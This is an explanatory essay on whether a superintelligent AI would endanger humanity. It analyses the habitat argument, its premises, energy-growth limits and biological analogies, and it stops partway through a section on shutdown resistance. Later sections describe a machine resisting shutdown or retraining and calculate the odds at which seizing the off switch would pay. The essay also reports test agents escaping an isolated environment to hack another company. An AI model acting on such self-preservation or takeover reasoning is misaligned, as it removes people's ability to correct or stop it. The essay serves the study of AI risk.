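# Would a Machine More Intelligent Than Humans Endanger Humanity? The Habitat Argument and the Case for Human Control

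## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning and strategy. People have long asked whether such a machine would endanger humanity. Some people argue that it would, even without malice, because it would need space, energy and materials that people also use, and because people might be able to switch it off. The main reply is that great capability does not bring hostile goals with it. Many calls to keep AI under human control start from the first position. Human control means people's practical ability to understand, correct, stop and limit AI systems. People can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, an operator may be able to stop a machine without understanding it at all.

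A plain yes or no to the question would not tell anyone much, because "more intelligent" and "dangerous" each cover several different things.

### What "more intelligent" and "dangerous" mean

Machines have long outdone people at single tasks. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) already described checkers programs that learned to beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Such a lead is harmless when it is limited to checkers, but a superintelligence would have it in almost every field. It would outperform a good scientist, negotiator or general roughly as a chess program outperforms a club player. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that some experts use the term for a system that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The choice of definition matters because a machine that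 met this higher standard could more easily overpower people, but would presumably also be harder to build.

"Intelligence" in this debate usually means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). It does not include kindness, wisdom or moral insight. To show that someone can have this skill without good sense, Bostrom borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His preferences look absurd, but he may still be an excellent planner. Anyone who counts moral insight as part of intelligence is asking a different question about superintelligence, and will probably reach a more comforting answer.

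"Dangerous" also needs a careful definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. In human extinction, everyone dies. In irreversible collapse, some people may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, people lose all real influence over the long-run course of events and any realistic way of regaining it, though they may remain healthy and prosperous.

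Extinction is the hardest outcome to argue for, because people live in scattered places and very different circumstances, and anyone who predicts it has to explain why nobody would adapt or hold out. Disempowerment could happen without any disaster, as people hand over one decision after another, although delegation does no lasting damage while they can still take the decisions back. In the expert literature, Amadori and colleagues find some writers who expect a single system to cooperate at first and then seize control, and others who expect people to cede control gradually as AI replaces them in economic, political and social roles.

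The same authors describe a separate fear they call the dominance doctrine, in which the first country or company to build a sufficiently advanced AI uses it to overpower everyone else. That may well be a serious danger, but it assumes that the machine obeys its owners, and the question here concerns a machine that does not.

Danger depends on more than capability. For a system that acts on its own, Sienicki and Sienicki also consider how much autonomy it has, what it can access, whether it persists over time, how well it handles strategy and how weak its safeguards are. A highly intelligent system that can only answer questions about protein chemistry, and that its operators can shut down at will, poses a different problem from a somewhat less intelligent one that runs a power grid.

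### Goals, and three machines that people confuse

Most of the argument depends on claims about goals. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some result. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. For example, a woman might file her tax return to stay out of trouble, and want to stay out of trouble so that she can enjoy life with her children. Filing the return and staying out of trouble are instrumental goals, and enjoying life with her children is her final goal.

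A system is misaligned when its goals differ from what its developers or users intend. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory makes bottles that nobody will buy, and the unsold stock bankrupts the owner before he realizes he should have stopped production months earlier. The machinery works as programmed, but its goal differs from the owner's, which was to run a profitable business.

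With these terms it becomes possible to separate three machines that popular accounts run together.

In films, the machine hates people or at least means them harm. It has a hostile goal, meaning that it aims to harm people. The best-known case is HAL 9000 from *2001*, which Wilks (2019) calls a "malign spaceship computer" in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*

An indifferent machine has no feelings about people. Bostrom imagines systems whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi or make as many paperclips as possible. If such a machine hurts people, it does so as a side effect of pursuing its goal. Bostrom argues that simple goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than a human-like set of values. He also warns against reading human motives into machines, a warning that applies to benevolence as well as ambition.

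A machine that tries to help people could also take decisions out of their hands. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) in its timeline of early ideas about AI risk. The story's robots carry out a directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" by interfering with every part of human life and lobotomizing people who resist. Gentler machines of this kind could leave people permanently disempowered without killing or injuring anyone.

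The argument that follows is about a machine that is indifferent to people. Evidence that AI systems bear people no ill will eases the worry about a hostile machine like HAL, but it does little to answer this argument. Sienicki and Sienicki call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question, since a system can do great damage without being hostile or conscious.

### The habitat argument, premise by premise

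An AI system needs electricity, chips, cooling, land and materials to run and grow, and an industry to supply them. Together these are its machine habitat. According to the habitat argument, a superintelligence would harm people because they occupy, use or endanger that habitat. Several contributors have made versions of the argument that differ in detail but share a structure of eight premises. The word in brackets shows whether a premise is mainly about physics, the machine's goals or power, meaning who can get their way against whom.

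1. (Goals) The superintelligence has final goals that reach into the future, and human welfare is either not among them or counts for too little to restrain it.
2. (Physics) It cannot pursue those goals without a machine habitat.

One branch treats people as an obstacle:

3. (Physics) People occupy or use land, energy and materials that the habitat could absorb, and these are limited enough that, past some point, the habitat can grow only at people's expense.
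4. (Goals) A larger habitat serves the final goals better, so the superintelligence has a reason to grow past that point.

The other branch treats people as a threat:

5. (Power) People can switch the superintelligence off, change its goals or build a rival to it.
6. (Goals) Any of these would set back its final goals, so it has a reason to take that ability away from people.

Both branches then need two more premises:

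7. (Power) The superintelligence can get its way against human resistance.
8. (Power) Overriding people costs it less than trading with them, working around them or settling somewhere else.

If all the premises of either branch hold, the superintelligence would harm people by killing them or ending their say over their future. Bostrom states both branches in one footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

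Either branch is enough for the conclusion, so a critic must refute a premise they share or refute both branches. Showing that the solar system holds plenty of energy and material for everyone weakens premise 3 but does not affect premise 5. The shared premises are better targets, and the main reply is an objection to one of them, premise 1.

Premise 8 is easy to overlook, but much of the argument depends on it. A machine with no concern for people also has no wish to hurt them, so it would do so only if that were easier than leaving them unharmed. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine would keep cooperating with people only until it expected to get more digits by destroying them. Premise 8 also depends partly on physics, because how hard it is to settle elsewhere depends on distances and on how hard it is to leave the Earth.

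Premises 5 and 7 are in tension. Once the machine can get its way, people can no longer reliably stop it, so they are much less of a threat to it. The threat branch seems to require either a period when neither side is sure to win or a rival machine that people could still build.

The premises about goals draw on two general theses that Bostrom states in his paper. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. This thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely engineers are to build them, so premise 1 could be true but the thesis doesn't establish it.

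The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources, because those means help achieve nearly any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008), and Bostrom named it and gave it its usual wording. The thesis supports premises 4 and 6, although researchers still dispute, in formal work, how widely it holds.

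Omohundro's favorite illustration was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In a March 2008 talk that he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that the robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't play chess when it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that the robot should also try to get more resources if they would improve its chess.

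Omohundro and Bostrom make claims of different strength, which affects how much the thesis can prove. Omohundro expected "drives" in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, but he defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for designers to counteract it. Bostrom avoided the word because it suggests an inner urge. People file their taxes without any drive to do so, and a machine could likewise protect itself purely because its plans required it. Bostrom also claimed less about how many systems would behave this way, saying that many agents are likely to seek these means across a wide range of goals and situations.

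### From Butler to the present

Fear of machine supremacy is older than the computer. In June 1863 the writer Samuel Butler addressed a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He predicted that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He expected them to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. He still called for every machine to be destroyed. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing thought, in a passage that Muehlhauser reprints, that machines would outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing added, in a passage that Wilks quotes, that humanity would feel "greatly humbled" even if it kept the machines subservient by "turning off the power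 at strategic moments". Wiener doubted in 1960 that people would know when to turn a machine off, since a fast one may have done the damage before anyone understands what it is doing. He also thought it contradictory to want a servant that is both perfectly clever and perfectly obedient: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." The statistician I. J. Good was more hopeful. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he held that human survival depended on building such a machine early. It could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. It would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. The habitat argument gives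 reasons to doubt that the machine would be so docile.

By late 2026 the question has become a practical one for the companies that build AI. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in June that with Claude's help its staff were writing eight times as much code as in 2024, though it said that the volume of code is an imperfect measure and that the true speedup is almost certainly lower. Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated software environment found a way onto the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI worked out what had happened only afterward. In September Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus for investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".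 In October Sienicki and Sienicki cautioned that many of the scenarios behind such warnings still depend on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated.

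## The argument that people would stand in the way of the machines' habitat

The obstacle branch of the habitat argument, in its serious form, is about the things people live on and use, mostly land, sunlight, water and energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarized this branch by writing that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of ..." MIRI's *The Problem*, a long case against building superintelligence posted in February 2025, repeats the line as a slogan. Human bodies themselves would supply little material. All the people alive weigh about 400 million tons together, less than the coal the world's mines dig up every month.

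### Why an indifferent machine would take people's share

Sam Altman gave a plain version of the argument in his essay *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), published the year he co-founded OpenAI. He thought the evil machine of science fiction was less likely than one that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while doing something else. For most goals, he wrote, a machine could use resources that people now use. He compared this to washing hands, which people do without wishing the bacteria any harm.

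The argument starts from the fact that a machine needs energy and matter to do anything, even inside a computer. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares defend this step in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). People did not evolve to care about what lies a hundred meters underground, but they dig giant pit mines because they want things made of metal. A machine whose only goal was to prove theorems would likewise have a use for copper, because it would need chips, and chips need power and cooling.

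Having more of these resources usually helps a machine achieve its goal. A machine with twice as many computers can search for better plans, recheck its work and keep spares in case something fails. This holds most clearly for goals that can never be completed, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The argument is weaker for small tasks that end, because a machine whose only goal is to sort one warehouse gains little from a second power station.

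People depend on resources that the machine could use. MIRI lists air, sunlight, water and food, all of which consist of matter or energy that would help with some other objective. A machine that places no value on people has no reason to leave these resources for them.

Soares addresses this last step in *But why would the AI kill us?* by answering the objection that the Earth holds very little energy compared with the rest of the universe. He thinks the only comparison that matters for an indifferent machine is between the energy it would get from the living world and the energy needed to collect it. If the machine would gain energy, it can take the living world's as well as the sun's. Similarly, people with thousands in the bank still pick up a ten-dollar bill from the sidewalk.

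Soares's estimate suggests that a machine would gain little by burning the biosphere for energy. He recalls, from a calculation he hasn't redone in years, that burning a square meter of biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square meter receives from the sun in a day. Burning every forest and field would therefore give the machine about ten days' worth of sunlight, once, which is worth having only if it takes almost no effort to get. Soares's other argument for the danger is much stronger. If a machine surrounded the sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze even if the machine had no use for anything on it. One commenter replied that keeping the Earth livable would probably delay a fast-growing machine by only about a month, so even a slight concern for people could save them.

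MIRI also argues that people could not rely on trading with the machine to survive, because people did not keep "trading" with horses after they had cars. People turned the surplus horses into glue, and the horses that remained depended on human affection. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if people rush into building such a machine, it will most likely consume the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end.

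The machine could also kill people without wanting anything they have. MIRI expects that a superintelligence might build self-replicating machinery so quickly that its heat and waste would make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Even scattered survivors would then have nowhere to live. AISafety.info, in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, accepts that people in remote areas might live through a nuclear war, but points out that the growth of an industrial civilization, unlike a nuclear blast, isn't confined to a limited area.

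### What data centers use and what people need

Machines already have a large habitat in data centers, which people build and run for their own purposes. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and it expects them to use 950 in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Those totals equal an average draw of about 55 gigawatts in 2025 and 108 in 2030. They include data centers that stream films and keep bank records, so AI accounts for only part of them.

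The equipment is also becoming denser. The IEA reports that by 2027 a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and that the data center will have to remove as much heat from each rack as 30 gas boilers produce.

UN University's *UN Scientists* (2026), which summarizes a study by the university's water institute, gives the broadest estimates for land and water. It projects that in 2030 the electricity for data centers will have a land footprint of more than 14,500 square kilometers, about twice the Jakarta metropolitan area, and a water footprint of 9.3 trillion liters. The land figure covers energy infrastructure and supply chains, and the water figure covers cooling and power generation.

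The university compares the projected water footprint to the basic domestic needs of the 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa. That works out to only 20 liters per person per day, and an average American uses about 15 times as much at home. Farms, factories and households withdraw roughly 4,000 trillion liters of fresh water a year, over 400 times the projected footprint. Farms and pasture cover about 48 million square kilometers, more than 3,000 times the projected land.

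The comparison is similar for power. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 0.8 terawatts in food, nearly 15 times what data centers draw now. Growing that food takes a lot of land because crops store only a small part of the sunlight that falls on them. Including heating, transport and industry, people use about 20 terawatts. The machine habitat's power use would have to grow several hundredfold to match that.

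Strain can appear locally long before then. UN University reports that data centers used 21% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban households. *AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Meta is building a site in Louisiana that will draw 2.3 gigawatts, twice what New Orleans uses on its hottest days. Conflicts over such sites show that machines and people draw on the same grids and rivers, though the conflicts are between companies and their neighbors, and no machine has chosen to start one.

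Human demand alone might drive a large expansion of data centers. Altman guessed on a podcast, quoted with dismay in The Daily Grail's *Future Slop*, that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time", though he added that people might put them in space instead.

### From 20 terawatts to 120,000

A simple calculation compares the power people use now with the sunlight the Earth absorbs to show how much growth would leave people without room.

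According to the IEA, 13 exajoules is 3% of the energy that the world's final users consume in a year, so the total is about 430 exajoules, or a steady 14 terawatts. Adding the energy lost in power stations and refineries brings it to about 20 terawatts.

The Earth presents a disk of about 127.5 million square kilometers to the sun, and each square meter of that disk receives 1,361 watts of sunlight, for a total of about 174,000 terawatts. The Earth reflects about 30% of this back into space and absorbs the remaining 120,000 terawatts or so.

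Growing from 20 terawatts to 120,000 is a 6,000-fold increase, which takes about 12.6 doublings (log₂ 6,000). An economy would get there in less than 13 years if its energy use doubled every year, and in about 377 years if it doubled every thirty. A habitat that started from today's data centers alone would first need another 8.5 doublings to reach 20 terawatts.

People would be in trouble well before the end of either path, though the reason depends on the source of power. Fusion and fission release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. Almost all of it ends up as heat, whatever the machine uses it for, and the planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space. A body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If the added heat is a fraction *f* of absorbed sunlight, the Earth's temperature has to rise by a factor of (1 + *f*)^¼ before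 the planet loses energy as fast as it gains it. The table applies this to an average surface temperature of 15°C, or 288 kelvin.

| Doublings from today | Power use (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Rough warming from waste heat | Time if each doubling takes 1 year | Time if each doubling takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,280 | 1% | 0.8°C | 6 years | 180 years |
| 8 | 5,120 | 4% | 3°C | 8 years | 240 years |
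| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 12°C | 10 years | 300 years |
| 12.6 | 120,000 | 100% | 54°C | 12.6 years | 377 years |

The warming figures are probably too low because the calculation holds clouds, ice and the greenhouse effect fixed. Warmer air would carry more water vapor and trap more heat.

Solar panels on the ground avoid most of this problem. The ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, so the panels add little heat, except where they cover something pale such as desert sand. But they take up land. A good panel yields about 40 watts per square meter, averaged over day and night. At that rate, six doublings would need an area slightly larger than Africa, and covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000 terawatts, just over eight doublings. Doubling the panels' efficiency would allow only one more.

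If the machine stays on Earth, the habitat becomes a grave threat to people after about eight doublings with either power source. By then, fusion would have raised the average temperature by at least 3°C, or solar power would have taken nearly all the farmland. The limits in premise 3 are real, but the world is now far from them. How soon it would reach them depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

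### Whether growth could be that fast

The thirty-year figure is close to the current rate for the whole economy. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that electricity use grew 3% in 2025, about 2.3 times as fast as total energy use. At those rates, electricity use would double in 23 years and total energy use in a little over 50. Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report* reports a similar forecast that world electricity use will nearly double by 2050.

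Some parts of the machine habitat are growing much faster. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* reports that data-center electricity use grew 12% a year over the five years to 2024, a rate that doubles it about every six years. In 2025 it grew 17%, and for data centers that focus on AI it grew 50%, fast enough to double in 21 months. The IEA also uses satellites to track "AI factories", the newest sites designed specifically for AI. Their capacity more than tripled in 18 months, which means it doubled in less than a year.

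This is the best evidence that one-year doublings are possible, but it comes from a small sector that can buy what it needs from a far larger economy. AI factories grow fast because other factories already make turbines, transformers and chips. Once the habitat had absorbed most of that output, it would have to double those factories and the mines that supply them to keep doubling every year.

Signs of this difficulty are already visible. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging as bottlenecks, on a timeline that runs to six years. The agency expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027 and data-center electricity use to only about double between 2025 and 2030, despite the boom in investment.

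A superintelligence wouldn't be held back by planning rules and could presumably design better factories, but it would still have to build them. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one contributor points out that AI systems could expand without people only if they could mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips. The contributor expects this to be a late milestone, and adds that AI would seem to need such self-sufficiency before it could drive humanity fully extinct. If an AI killed the people who supply its parts before then, it would soon be unable to replace parts that failed.

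MIRI's argument that growth would be much faster begins with speed of thought. It asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time. It expects the machine to get around this by planning carefully and using very small machines or engineered microbes, which can run tests and build things much faster than human-scale equipment.

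Solar-powered machinery that copies itself quickly isn't an absurd idea, because living things already do this. Some bacteria double in 20 minutes, and duckweed, a floating plant that runs on sunlight, can double in a couple of days until its pond runs out of nutrients. But duckweed can't make industrial goods such as computer chips, and nobody has built an artificial version that can.

MIRI's timeline of a few months would require growth far faster than one doubling a year. An economy that started at today's full size would have to double every 15 days to complete eight doublings in four months. If the machine started with only today's data centers, its economy would have to double about once a week. No law of physics is known to rule this out, but the only evidence for it is an analogy with living things and a guess about what a superintelligence could invent.

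Some critics in the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem* think the whole case depends on this kind of speed. One of them argued that a three-year window with AI systems of roughly human ability would make an AI takeover about three times less likely, because people could study and use those systems. A defender of the document compared the situation to raising a dragon in a city. The defender argued that even if the dragon takes ten years to mature rather than a day, what its keepers learned from the baby must still hold for the adult on the first day it can burn down the city.

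Both have a point. Slow growth would not make an indifferent machine care about people, and doubling every thirty years would still crowd them out after 240 years. But people would have generations to notice and respond. The claim that the machine's expansion endangers everyone now alive depends on fast doubling, and there is little evidence that a whole economy could double that fast.

### Gorillas, ants and extinct relatives

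Defenders of the habitat argument often cite examples from biology of a capable species that ruins a less capable one without meaning to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell speaks of the "gorilla problem". Gorillas are stronger than people but less clever, and their survival now depends on human decisions.

Conservation data support part of this comparison. In 2019 IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, ranked changes in land and sea use as the leading direct cause of damage to nature since 1970, ahead of hunting and fishing, climate change, pollution and invasive species. Farmers who clear a forest are rarely motivated by hostility toward the animals that live there.

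Habitat loss explains less of the extinctions that have already happened. In 2023 the same body found that invasive species had played a major part in 60% of recorded extinctions of animals and plants. Gorillas suffer from hunting and Ebola as well as from the loss of forest. Mountain gorillas have recovered to more than 1,000 because governments and charities worked hard to protect them. Their recovery fits the view that a weaker species survives only if a stronger one allows it, but it also shows that the stronger species may care whether the weaker one survives.

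Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, uses the example of ants. People who build a suburb destroy the ant colonies beneath it because they are more powerful than the ants and want something different, not because they hate them. The example illustrates harm through indifference very well, but it is a poor forecast of extinction. Ants are doing fine despite the colonies lost to construction, because they live almost everywhere on land and people have never needed all of it. The bacteria in Altman's example have also survived hand-washing. Whether people would be as lucky as ants depends on whether the machine stops expanding while there is still livable land, which is again the question about growth.

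*Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post by the user kpurens on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that many species disappeared soon after people reached the Americas, Australia and the islands of Polynesia, especially large mammals that competed with humans directly or indirectly. The post rejects climate change as the main cause because animals in the Americas had lived through many similar changes without major losses. Africa lost far fewer large animals, perhaps because they had evolved alongside humans. Dogs also did well, by becoming partners to humans.

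This is better evidence than a single example, because the same pattern recurs in several places that people reached at different times. But it covers only one intelligent species, and hunting probably killed many of those animals, which is a different mechanism from the habitat argument's. Africa's example offers people little comfort, because its animals had hundreds of thousands of years to get used to humans, while people might have a few years to get used to a superintelligence.

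A commenter on the post offers a closer comparison. Perhaps a dozen species of upright, highly social, humanlike apes have lived in the last several million years, and only one remains. The commenter is too confident in claiming that our ancestors outcompeted and extinguished the others. Researchers still dispute how much climate, small populations and interbreeding contributed to the end of the Neanderthals, and several of the older species died out before modern humans existed. The comparison still shows that intelligence close to the human level did not save the Neanderthals.

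All of these comparisons leave out people's ability to negotiate, which gorillas, ants and mammoths lacked. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) models a machine that gives human welfare no weight and wants the zinc that people own. If people can punish theft, the machine does better by paying for the zinc. If they can't punish theft but can flee to a rival machine, it steals less so as not to drive them away. Even a machine with no rivals has a reason to take only part of what people make, as long as it is patient, because people it has ruined would produce nothing for it to take later.

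Neanderthals could presumably communicate too, so the ability to bargain doesn't guarantee survival. Thompson's results also assume that human output is worth having, an assumption MIRI challenges with its point about horses. Once a machine can produce everything more cheaply without people, it loses nothing by ruining them, and what they still own is material it could use. Thompson's argument is therefore weaker for a self-sufficient machine, the habitat argument's main concern, than for one that still needs human labor.

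The other difference is that people build the machine. Gorillas had no influence over how human minds developed, but AI developers choose what to train, what to reward, what to connect to the power grid and whether to build the system at all. MIRI answers that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than design them, and so can't reliably give them a chosen goal. That may be right, but a biological analogy can't settle it, because no animal has trained the species it competes with.

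### Substrate-needs convergence

The arguments so far assume a machine that has goals and plans how to achieve them. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, has proposed a version of the habitat argument that does not need this assumption, and Remmelt Ellen has explained and defended it to AI safety researchers. They call it substrate-needs convergence. It claims that self-maintaining machines would drift toward changing the environment to suit their substrate, the physical material they are made of, whatever goals their designers had given them.

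The argument describes a process like natural selection. A machine civilization would consist of a vast number of parts, including chips, robots, power plants and the factories that replace them. These parts affect their surroundings in countless small ways, through heat, chemicals and the other machines they cause to exist, and no control system can track or correct every effect. Some uncorrected effects happen to help the parts that produce them last longer or multiply. Over time those parts become more common, and so do their effects. The machines don't need to intend this, just as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without intending to.

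Artificial parts also do well in conditions that would kill people. Chip factories use very high temperatures and toxic chemicals, computing can be more efficient in extreme cold, and oxygen and water corrode metal. Landry and Ellen argue that if selection keeps favoring whatever suits the machines, it will eventually push conditions on the planet outside the narrow range in which people can live.

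Microbes did something like this more than two billion years ago, when they began to fill the air with oxygen, a waste product that was poisonous to much of the life around them. The microbes had no goals, yet the oxygen probably killed many of the organisms that couldn't tolerate it. Relatives of those organisms survive in mud, deep sediment and animal guts.

The argument does not depend on premise 1. If it is sound, showing that a superintelligence began with kind goals would not be enough to rule out the danger. Landry and Ellen go further and hold that lasting control of such machines is impossible in principle.

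That stronger claim has drawn the most criticism. One critic asked why a machine civilization couldn't be taught to stay off the Earth, given that parents can toilet train a child. Ellen replied that evolution has shaped children to listen to the adults they depend on, that a child's mistakes do only local damage, and that a growing population of machines would always include some that broke the rule. The critic accepted that machines haven't evolved to listen to people but said alignment researchers are trying to give them similar traits by design. The critic also argued that human societies have resisted dangerous incentives for generations, and that a superhuman system might do so far more reliably. The critic concluded that Landry and Ellen had described a plausible danger but were wrong to call it a logical certainty.

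The comparison to evolution also has a problem. Selection needs variation that passes from one generation to the next. Living things supply it because they copy their genes imperfectly, whereas computers can copy a program exactly and check the copy against the original. To keep its goals, or its restraint, a superintelligence could use the same methods to find and remove parts that had drifted. Ellen replies that such error correction covers the code but not all the physical effects of the hardware that runs it. This is true, but an uncorrected effect matters to the argument only if it helps its own causes spread faster than the machines or their owners notice and respond. Landry and Ellen give no estimate of how often that would happen or how long it would take.

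Machines that need extreme conditions would not necessarily need an extreme planet. A chip factory keeps its heat inside furnaces and its chemicals inside pipes, because controlling a small space is cheaper than changing the conditions outside. Engineers commonly recommend that the air entering servers be between 18 and 27°C, which most people would find comfortable. Machines might still heat the Earth or cover it if they grew enormously, for the reasons given in the growth calculation, but the danger to people would then come much more from the machines' scale than from their being made of silicon rather than flesh.

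## The argument that people would be a threat because they can switch machines off

According to the threat branch of the habitat argument, a machine could have a reason to act against people because they can stop it. This reason does not depend on how much land or energy the machine uses, so even a machine that fit in a single building could have it. A machine is less likely to achieve a goal that takes time if somebody may halt the work partway through. People's power to halt the work is therefore an obstacle, whether the machine's goal is to cure a disease or to count grains of sand.

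### Self-preservation without a survival instinct

Omohundro wrote in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) that roboticists often answer nervous onlookers' questions about safety with "We can always unplug it!" He argued that this isn't reassuring, because his chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged so that it could keep playing, even though nobody gave it a fear of death. Stuart Russell made the same point in *Scientific American* about a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee if it is "dead".

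Bostrom's version covers any agent with a final goal that extends into the future. An agent that survives can usually do more to advance its goal, so it has an instrumental reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. Bostrom thinks that keeping the same final goals is, in a sense, even more fundamental. Software can copy itself, so losing one copy may matter very little to its goals, but a copy with different goals would not pursue the original ones. A machine with good backups might therefore accept a shutdown but still resist retraining.

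MIRI argues that this resistance comes from the same trait that makes a machine useful. A machine can finish a long project only if it keeps finding ways around obstacles, and an operator who interferes is one more obstacle. But persistence may not always lead to resistance. Good employees are persistent, and most of them still stop when the boss cancels the project. MIRI would presumably answer that employees stop because they also care about their jobs, their reputations and other people, and that nobody knows how to give a machine a reliable equivalent.

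### How good the odds have to be

Suppose a machine needs ten years to finish a project, and each year there is a 5% chance that people will shut it down for good. Its chance of getting through all ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Whatever the project is, there is about a 40% chance that people will shut the machine down before it finishes.

Suppose the machine could try to take the off switch away from people. If the attempt succeeds, the machine is certain to finish. If it fails, people shut the machine down at once. The machine's chance of finishing is then the same as the attempt's chance of success, so trying improves its odds only if that chance is above 60%. A machine that put the chance at 50% would do better to leave the switch alone.

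The break-even point depends heavily on how long the project takes and how likely people are to use the switch. The table shows the machine's chance of finishing if it does nothing, and an attempt only helps if its chance of success is higher.

| Yearly chance of shutdown | One-year project | Ten-year project | Fifty-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 8% |
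| 20% | 80% | 11% | under 0.01% |

A machine gains almost nothing from a revolt if its task is short or its owners have little reason to shut it down. But a machine with a fifty-year plan and nervous owners could rationally attempt one even with a very small chance of success.

The machine also needs people to run the power stations and replace broken chips. Without them, it might have only an 80% chance of finishing its task even after a successful revolt. It would then need a 75% chance of winning (0.6 ÷ 0.8) to break even. If its chance of finishing without people were below 60%, even a revolt certain to succeed would make it less likely to finish.

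An incentive to act therefore doesn't establish that a machine will act. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses Omohundro's paper on AI drives, separates the claim that a generic AI design could end up with these drives from the claim that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in the paper for the weaker claim. Supporting the stronger claim also requires facts about the machine's chances of success and its alternatives, which the argument alone doesn't provide.

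Suspicion can also make these odds more dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other. People might fear that an AI was about to gain the upper hand, while the AI expected them to shut it down. In the ten-year example, if suspicion raised the yearly chance of shutdown from 5% to 20%, the machine would need only an 11% chance of winning instead of 60%. That would give people good reason to be even more suspicious. Unless the two sides could reach a bargain, both might then be tempted to strike first, even though both would prefer to cooperate.

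Rendall and colleagues think this standoff would happen before the machine becomes superintelligent. They call it a fallacy that people could simply switch it off after that. A superintelligence could spread copies of itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or hack into critical systems to gain bargaining power. In the example, this amounts to claiming that its chance of winning would be close to 100%. If they are right, the 60% threshold offers no protection.

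### The veto argument

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) gives the most carefully qualified philosophical version of this argument. Clark defines a veto as people's standing power to change, limit, suspend or end a machine's pursuit of its goal. The strength of the veto depends on whether people can intervene and how likely they are to do so. If the chance of intervention is *v* and the machine expects to lose *L* when it happens, the veto lowers the expected value of the goal by *d = vL*. In the ten-year example, *v* is 40% and *L* is the whole project.

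Clark says that this result is nearly true by definition once its conditions hold, so the conditions matter most. The machine must need to keep operating, with the same goal, for some time. Its goal must also be "settled", meaning that the machine sees no benefit in human intervention, either to teach it about its goal or to catch its mistakes. A machine that was sure of its goal but knew it sometimes made mistakes might welcome supervision.

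A settled machine can respond to the veto in four ways:

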